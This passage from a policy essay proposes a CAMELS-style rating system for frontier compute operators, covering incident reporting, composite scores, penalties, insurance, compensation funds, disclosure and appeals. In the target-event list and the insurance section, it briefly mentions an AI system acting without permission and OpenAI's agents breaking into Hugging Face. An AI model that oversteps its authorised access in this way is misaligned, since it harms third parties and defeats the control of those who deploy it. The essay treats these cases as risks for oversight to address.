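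If an operator has no incidents in a year, the supervisor has no response times to measure. It could instead run a drill, staging a harmless breach without warning and timing each step of the staff's response, including the phone call to a pretend victim.

### The incentive to hide incidents

OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by searching its old records. If it had not searched, it would have had one fewer incident to report and might have received a better score. Any rating that penalizes incidents gives operators a reason to search less carefully, describe a breach as a malfunction, or keep quiet.

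Operators can have a strong financial incentive to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an incident would cost an operator $2 million in lost business and extra supervision, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will expose it if the operator hides it. Hiding it would save the operator money on average unless the penalty exceeded $20 million. If the chance of exposure were 50 percent, a penalty above $4 million would be enough to make reporting the less expensive choice. A supervisor can therefore encourage reporting by reducing its cost, raising the penalty for hiding incidents or making exposure more likely.

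The simplest way to make operators less reluctant to report incidents is to leave the number of incidents out of the score. Under the illustrative scale, an operator that catches 20 incidents within hours does better than one that ignores a single incident for a month. Aviation offers a precedent. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. Australia seems likely to adopt a version of this idea. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties.

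It is harder to protect an operator's security score when the operator reports a weakness. If it reports that a thief nearly reached a model's weights, the examiner can't ignore the weakness. One compromise is to leave the score unchanged for a fixed period, say 60 days, if the operator found the weakness itself, has temporarily blocked it and is carrying out an agreed repair. If the operator can't block the weakness, the score should fall at once, even though this will discourage some reports.

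Confidentiality also makes reporting an incident less damaging to the operator, as it does for banks. But an operator has to tell the victims of a breach, who may tell others, so it could not be sure the incident would stay confidential.

To discourage concealment, a supervisor could give a 5 for incident response to any operator that deliberately hides a serious incident, however well it handled the incident. CIRCIA combines pressure to report with protection for companies that do. It generally stops agencies from using a company's report as the sole basis for enforcement against it, but lets the cybersecurity agency subpoena a company that fails to report. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that companies must also keep the relevant records for two years. A compute supervisor would want the same duty, because OpenAI could reconstruct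 the June events in August only from records it had kept.

A supervisor is more likely to catch an operator hiding incidents if it has other sources of information. It can check an operator's reports against the operator's logs, take reports from victims and reward employees who reveal a cover-up. It can also secretly stage harmless breaches and count how many the operator reports. Suppose examiners stage 20 in a year and the operator reports 15 of them, along with 30 real breaches. If the operator reports real breaches at the same 75 percent rate, about 40 took place and about 10 are missing from its reports. Staged breaches may be easier to notice than real ones, in which case more are missing. The estimate also doesn't show whether the operator hid the missing breaches or never noticed them, so examiners would have to check whether its staff had received alerts.

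## Combining the scores and attaching consequences

A supervisor that has scored an operator's screening, security and incident response still has to decide how worried to be about the operator as a whole. No regulator has a method for this. The components, rules and consequences proposed here are illustrative, as are the figures in the examples.

### What the composite should predict

A bank's composite rating points to the danger that the bank will fail and cost the insurance fund money. A compute operator can be solvent, profitable and dangerous, so its composite needs a different target. One possibility is the chance that at least one of the following will happen at a facility within two years:

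- serious misuse, in which someone rents or hijacks the machines, or an AI system running on them acts without permission, and people die or suffer more than $100 million in damage;
- theft of a frontier model's weights;
- unreported large-scale use, in which someone passes 10^26 operations and the government does not get the report it is owed.

An unreported training run may harm nobody, but it leaves the government unaware of a model it might have wanted to check. Unreported runs are also likely to be more common than theft or disaster, which makes them easier to count.

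Outages are a harder case. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to help prevent attacks on widely used models that could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. A shutdown by hijackers would count as serious misuse if it did enough damage. The target should exclude ordinary outages, because customers notice them immediately and operators already lose money from them.

The supervisor also has to decide how to weigh likelihood against harm, which the bank council's proposed test of "material financial risk" leaves open. Suppose one operator has a 2 percent chance of losing a model to thieves and another has a 10 percent chance of failing to report a harmless training run. If the supervisor treats a theft as ten times as serious as a reporting failure, the first operator has a risk score of 0.2 and the second 0.1. The supervisor could reasonably choose a different multiple, but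 it should publish the one it uses.

### Reporting and management

The composite needs two more components. The first is reporting to the authorities, which Heim and colleagues treat as related to a provider's other jobs but distinct from them. Reporting should have its own score because the government has to rely on operators' reports between examinations.

Examiners need to distinguish reporting failures carefully from failures in the other components. An operator has a screening problem if it never noticed that four accounts had the same owner, but a reporting problem if it noticed and left the accounts out of its report. After a breach, the incident response score covers how quickly the operator gave notice, and the reporting score covers whether the notice was true and complete.

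Examiners can check the routine reports against the totals they recalculated for the screening score. If the hypothetical cluster of 50,000 accelerators performs 6.3 × 10^26 operations in a year and its operator reports 5.2 × 10^26, the error is only 17 percent, but the missing operations would be enough for a training run above the threshold. Examiners can also check the reports against electricity bills, since an operator can edit its own logs more easily than the utility's meter. A hall that the operator reports as idle should not use nearly as much power as a busy one.

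Management is harder to define without the double counting that bankers complain about. Examiners could record each fault under only one component, and assign it to management if it would still matter after the operator fixed the immediate problem. If former employees can still log in, that is a security fault, and the operator can close their accounts in an hour. If managers had refused three requests for staff to do this work, that would be a management fault, because the refusal would still matter after the accounts were closed.

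The management score would then cover whether bad news reaches the board, whether security staff can stop a job or refuse a customer, whether spending on controls keeps up with growth, and whether managers have kept the promises they made after the last examination. It should leave out compliance with the law. The Federal Register notice on CAMELS asks whether including compliance in the management rating could make a single violation count twice. The risk of double counting would be greater here, because most of an operator's legal duties would concern matters the other four components already cover.

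The illustrative scales for screening, security and incident response mention whether managers are fixing the problems. Once management has its own score, the supervisor should delete those phrases.

| Score | Reporting | Management |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examiners can reproduce the operator's totals and find only trivial errors | The board hears bad news quickly, and security staff can stop a job without asking the sales department |
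| 2 | There are small errors, none large enough to hide a run above the threshold | Managers keep most promises to the supervisor, and spending on controls has only minor gaps |
| 3 | Errors could hide such a run but appear accidental | Managers often miss deadlines, or overrule security staff without recording why |
| 4 | The operator has left out reportable use or incidents, or cannot explain what many of its machines were doing | Directors are unaware of serious problems or won't pay to fix them |
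| 5 | The operator files false reports on purpose | Nobody in charge is able or willing to control the facility |

A board that spends too little on controls will probably still cause poor scores in several components. That is acceptable if each score is based on different evidence. The supervisor can later check whether adding the management score improves predictions made from the other four, and drop it if it doesn't.

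### An operator with one bad score

A fictional operator, Larkfield, runs the cluster of 50,000 accelerators. It sells a fifth of its capacity to resellers that refuse to name their customers. Those customers use 1.26 × 10^26 operations a year, 26 percent more than the reporting threshold, so examiners give Larkfield a 4 for screening. It gets a 2 each for security, incident response, reporting and management.

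Larkfield's average score is (4 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5, or 2.4, which rounds to 2. If the composite were the worst component score, Larkfield would get a 4. Under limits like those in CAMELS, the 4 for screening would normally rule out a composite of 2, so Larkfield could expect a 3 at best.

An average is easy to check, and a small mistake in one component changes it only slightly. The research on bank examiners also gives fixed weights some support. But an average lets good physical security make up for poor knowledge of customers. Even if Larkfield knowingly served legally barred customers and got a 5 for screening, its average would be 2.6, and its composite only a 3.

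Using the worst score as the composite makes sense because one weakness, such as poor security against theft or poor screening of dangerous customers, would probably be enough to cause a disaster. However, this rule makes the composite very sensitive to examiners' mistakes. Suppose an operator deserves a 2 on all five components, and examiners have a 5 percent chance of wrongly giving it a 3 on each. If the mistakes are independent, the operator has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, chance of an undeserved composite of 3. An operator with a single 4 would also have little reason to keep its other scores from worsening to 4, since its composite would stay the same.

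The limits used in CAMELS prevent a severe weakness from disappearing into an average, and they still let examiners distinguish an operator with one 4 from an operator with five. However, the composite can depend heavily on whether examiners give the weak component a 3 or a 4. The limits also set only the best composite an operator can normally get, so examiners still have to decide whether the operator deserves a worse one.

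Changing the weights does not fix the problem with averaging the scores. The next table shows the result when one component is rated 4 and the other four are rated 2.

| Weights | Average if screening is the 4 | Average if management is the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Screening and security 30% each, response and reporting 15% each, management 10% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Management 40%, the others 15% each | 2.3 | 2.8 |

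Larkfield would get a 3 with the middle set of weights and a 2 with the others, although nothing at the facility has changed. Its average is 2 + 2w, where w is the weight on screening. The average rounds to 3 once w reaches 25 percent and to 4 once w reaches 75 percent, which would be an implausibly high weight.

A better way to choose between the rules is to compare operators' risk of the target outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that a component rated 2 creates a 0.5 percent chance of a target event within two years, a component rated 3 a 2 percent chance and a component rated 4 a 10 percent chance. If the risks are independent, Larkfield, with one 4 and four 2s, has a total risk of 1 − (0.9 × 0.995⁴), or about 12 percent. An operator with five 3s has a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 percent. Larkfield is more dangerous even though its average is better. When risk rises this steeply from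 one rating to the next, a rule that gives extra weight to the worst score works better. Bank failures do rise steeply as ratings worsen, but nobody knows whether the same is true of compute facilities.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes a long-running tension between bright-line rules and regulators' discretion. A compute supervisor could combine the two by starting from the CAMELS limits and letting examiners move the composite by one point if they explain why in writing. Larkfield would start at 3. If examiners learned that one of its hidden customers had already passed the threshold, they could justify a 4, because one of the events the composite is meant to predict would have happened.

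Reporting needs a stricter rule. If an operator gets a 4 or 5 for reporting, its composite should be no better than that score, because the other scores depend partly on records that examiners can no longer trust.

### A schedule of consequences

A compute rating would need a statute to give it consequences like those of a bank rating. The schedule below is one possibility. "Large" customers are those using more than 10^24 operations a year, the level at which the illustrative screening scale requires full checks.

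| Composite | Examinations | Corrections | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every 12 months | The operator fixes minor faults itself | None |
| 2 | Every 12 months, with a test of weak areas after six | The operator agrees on dates with examiners | None |
| 3 | Every six months | The board approves a plan within 30 days | No new large customers of the kind involved in the fault |
| 4 | Examiners stay on site | The supervisor issues a binding order with deadlines | No added capacity and no new large customers |
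| 5 | Examiners stay on site | The supervisor must approve the managers and a plan for moving customers | Suspension of dangerous work, or of the whole facility if necessary |

More frequent examinations are the easiest consequence to defend. They take some of the operator's staff time, barely affect its customers, and would be feasible at even the largest company. But they only find problems, and a supervisor short of engineers might hesitate to assign a 3 because that rating would double its own work.

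Correction plans are also easy to tailor to the problem. National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision* explains that agencies may set a lower threshold for acting, and require more extensive corrections, as a bank's risks increase. A compute supervisor could likewise require more of a facility that stores unreleased frontier models than of one that runs only public models. Large operators are unlikely to refuse a plan openly. They are more likely to agree to one and then miss its deadlines, so the statute could automatically worsen an operator's management score after a second missed deadline.

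A ban on new customers is proportionate when it matches the weakness. Larkfield could keep signing up developers it can identify but take no new resellers. That would inconvenience some companies looking for capacity without interrupting anyone's work. The same ban would be pointless at a facility with weak defenses against theft, where the supervisor should instead forbid the operator to store any more frontier models. So a 4 on one component should bring its own limits, whatever the composite is. Larkfield would then face restrictions on resellers even if its composite were 2.

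Limits on added capacity would have more effect on a big operator, because growth is its main goal. At a hypothetical price of $2 per accelerator-hour, keeping 50,000 new accelerators switched off costs up to $2.4 million a day in lost sales, or $216 million over 90 days. That would be out of proportion to a few late reports, so the schedule reserves it for a 4. Existing customers would keep their service, but AI developers who had planned around the new machines would have to wait or pay more elsewhere.

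Limiting a large firm's growth has a precedent in banking. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks, from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The cap stayed in place until June 2025, which shows that even an expensive restriction can take years to work. A supervisor can impose such a limit without switching off anything people already use, which makes it politically easier than a suspension.

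Suspension does more harm to bystanders than any other consequence. A company that trains frontier models may also run software for hospitals, banks and the government, and may even store the supervisor's own files. Some customers could need months or years to move elsewhere. A supervisor would hardly dare to close such a company's facilities, and the company would know this.

The threat becomes more believable if the supervisor can suspend part of a facility. The supervisor could stop large training runs while leaving everyday services running, or cut off one tenant or one hall. Operators could also be required to keep a tested plan for moving critical customers, so that officials would know in advance what a suspension would interrupt.

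It would be better for Congress to make the milder consequences automatic and leave suspension to a senior official who has to explain the decision either way. Making suspension automatic at a composite of 5 would stop officials from backing down after the rating is set, but it might also make examiners reluctant to give a 5. An examiner who knows that a 5 will shut down a hospital's software has a strong reason to give a 4 instead.

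### What could replace deposit-insurance pricing

Compute operators have no equivalent of the FDIC, because nobody has promised to pay for harm done with their machines. Liability insurance, supervisory fees and a mutual fund among operators could each tie what an operator pays to its rating, but in different ways.

Private insurers are mostly moving away from AI risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusion regimes. It found that insurers now explicitly cover some losses and are excluding others. Some losses also fall under older policies that never mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover.

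Silent cover is shrinking. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause in general liability policies to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed across 49 states by mid-2026. State commissioners approved more than 80 percent of the requests for AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so.

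A few specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth," in an article that Hindustan Times republished as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its share offering that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

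Insurers have good reasons for caution. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against the nine usual criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. One problem is the maximum possible loss, since a fault in a single model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Another is that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, in which one severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario is not a forecast. If it happened, an insurer with a $50 million policy would bear only 0.05 percent of the loss, so the premium could reflect only that share of the harm, however bad the operator's rating.

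Compute operators should be able to insure their buildings and machines, since the broker Aon calls AI data centers "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity," according to Hindustan Times. That cover would pay an operator for a fire in its server hall, but not necessarily pay anyone harmed by one of its customers. Specialist AI policies may not help, because some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, as Bloomberg Law notes. An operator that rents out machines may not know what models its tenants run.

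Even unlimited liability insurance would price the operator's legal liability rather than the harm to victims. An insurer pays only if its customer is legally responsible, and a court might not hold an operator responsible for what a tenant did. Victims may also have little power to get compensation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

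Optimists expect the market to grow as cyber insurance did. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whom CSIS cites, think worries about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. But growth alone would not make insurers good supervisors. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on making customers secure. CSIS adds that these insurers never acquired the tools to examine their customers' defenses from the inside. A supervisor could give insurers some of that information by sharing its ratings in confidence, but competition might still lead some of them to ignore a bad score.

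Supervisory fees are simpler because the supervisor needs no loss data to set them. Poorly rated operators take more of its time, so it can charge them more. The OCC has long added a surcharge to the fees of banks with a composite rating of 3 or worse. Suppose Larkfield's basic fee is $5 million a year and a rating of 3 increases it by half. The extra $2.5 million is about 0.3 percent of the $876 million Larkfield would earn by renting out every accelerator all year at $2 an hour. A board would notice that amount, but a limit on growth would cost Larkfield much more. The surcharge should go to the Treasury, because a supervisor that kept it would profit from giving bad ratings.

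A mutual compensation fund would be the closest equivalent to deposit insurance. Operators would have to compensate victims of the events that the composite rating is meant to predict, and those with worse ratings would pay larger shares. CSIS recommends a model based on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on nuclear accidents. Under that law, each reactor's operator carries private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident exceeds that coverage, and the government provides a backstop. An industry report that CSIS cites outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and a shared pool in the low tens of billions of dollars.

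Suppose 12 equally large operators share a $10 billion loss. Ten have a composite of 2 and pay one share each, one has a 3 and pays two shares, and one has a 4 and pays four. Each of the 16 shares is $625 million, so the operator with the 4 owes $2.5 billion. If such a loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, being rated 3 instead of 2 costs an operator an average of about $6 million a year. The operators would also have a reason to watch one another, as nuclear companies do through INPO.

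CSIS warns that the nuclear comparison fits AI models poorly, because models are used in millions of places while reactors are few, fixed and known to a single regulator. Frontier compute facilities are much more like reactors. But unlike a reactor accident, which happens at the reactor, the theft of a model in Virginia could cause damage anywhere, years later. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the fund had to pay. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until January 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of cover. Congress would therefore have to define in advance the events that trigger payment, and it could use the same definitions as the composite.

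Membership would have to be compulsory, or the safest operators would leave. A company should not be able to avoid membership by insuring itself through a captive, an insurer it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, but a captive moves the risk to another part of the same company and gives no outsider a reason to check it.

Some states are trying legal protection as a reward for verification. From July 2027, Connecticut will license up to five independent bodies to verify AI systems, and courts will give their findings some weight in civil cases. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable for harms in the verified category. CSIS favors this approach, but Fathom, the nonprofit that devised it, sponsored CSIS's research. If a good compute rating gave similar protection, an examiner's mistake could leave victims without compensation,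 so courts should treat the rating only as evidence.

Fees are the best place to start. A fund could follow once the supervisor has some experience with the ratings. Private insurance is too small for now to do more than supplement the fund.

### Who should see the ratings

Data centers have no depositors who might start a run, but publishing their ratings would still be risky. A 4 for security would help thieves choose a target, and a 4 for screening would show dangerous customers where to apply.

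Reporting and management scores are less useful to an attacker. But if the supervisor published those two and the composite, readers could work out much of the rest. A composite of 4 alongside 2s for reporting and management would show that something was badly wrong with screening, security or incident response. Industry-wide averages would not hide much either if there were only a dozen operators.

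Customers have a stronger claim to the information, especially AI developers who store their models at the facility. Banks can already obtain examination reports on their technology suppliers. A compute supervisor could show the security and incident response scores to large customers who have passed screening and promised confidentiality. The public could see all the scores after a delay, for example a year after an operator has fixed its most serious faults. If the operator never fixes them, the supervisor should have to publish a summary without technical details, since permanent secrecy would mainly protect the operator.

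### Appeals

Like banks, operators should be able to appeal to reviewers who are independent of the examiners. Speed matters more than in most bank appeals, because a limit on capacity can cost millions of dollars a day. A panel could decide within ten working days whether to lift the limit during the appeal, and take another two months to review the rating itself. The limit should normally stay in place if the fault could let someone steal a model.

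Finding reviewers would be difficult because few people understand frontier data centers, and many of those who do have worked for an operator or hope to. Retired engineers and staff from national laboratories could fill some of the positions, provided they disclosed their investments and past employers.

Operators will not appeal against ratings that are too generous. Regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the firms they oversee, makes such ratings more likely. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* singles out capture among the problems that tend to affect this kind of regulation. To guard against this, the supervisor could rotate its examiners and send a second team to a few operators chosen at random each year. The second team should be able to make a rating better or worse, so that operators cannot treat its visit as another chance to appeal.

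### Checking the ratings with few operators

Researchers could test bank ratings against hundreds of failures, but a compute supervisor might have 15 operators and go years without a disaster. Suppose it gives 12 of them a composite of 1 or 2, and each of those 12 has a 1 percent chance of a target event in a given year. The other three have worse ratings and a 10 percent chance each. These ratings would be excellent because they separate operators whose risks differ tenfold.

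After five years, there would still be a 21 percent chance (0.9¹⁵) that no badly rated operator had suffered an event, and a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) that at least one well-rated operator had. Either outcome could easily lead the public to conclude that the ratings were useless. Worthless ratings could also look good by chance. Some events would never be discovered, since a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place.

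The supervisor would learn more from frequent, harmless tests. It could place disguised orders, stage breaches and plant errors for the operator's own staff to find. If examiners used all the results to set the scores, the scores would match them automatically, so a separate team should run some of the tests and keep the results from the examiners. If operators with a 4 for screening accept many more of that team's disguised orders than operators with a 2, the score does reflect how well operators screen orders. This comparison would expose a score that predicts nothing, though it would not prove that a score predicts disasters.

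Two teams could also rate every operator independently in the first year. With 15 operators and five components, that would give 75 pairs of scores to compare. If the teams often disagreed about management but seldom about reporting, the supervisor would know to rewrite the management definitions before attaching expensive consequences to the scores.

Near misses could also help. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, with confidential voluntary reports for routine problems and compulsory reports for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. A compute supervisor could add near misses from smaller data centers, which far outnumber frontier facilities and whose operators make some of the same mistakes. These smaller centers face less capable attackers, so their records would be more useful for studying careless screening and late repairs than theft by a foreign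 state.
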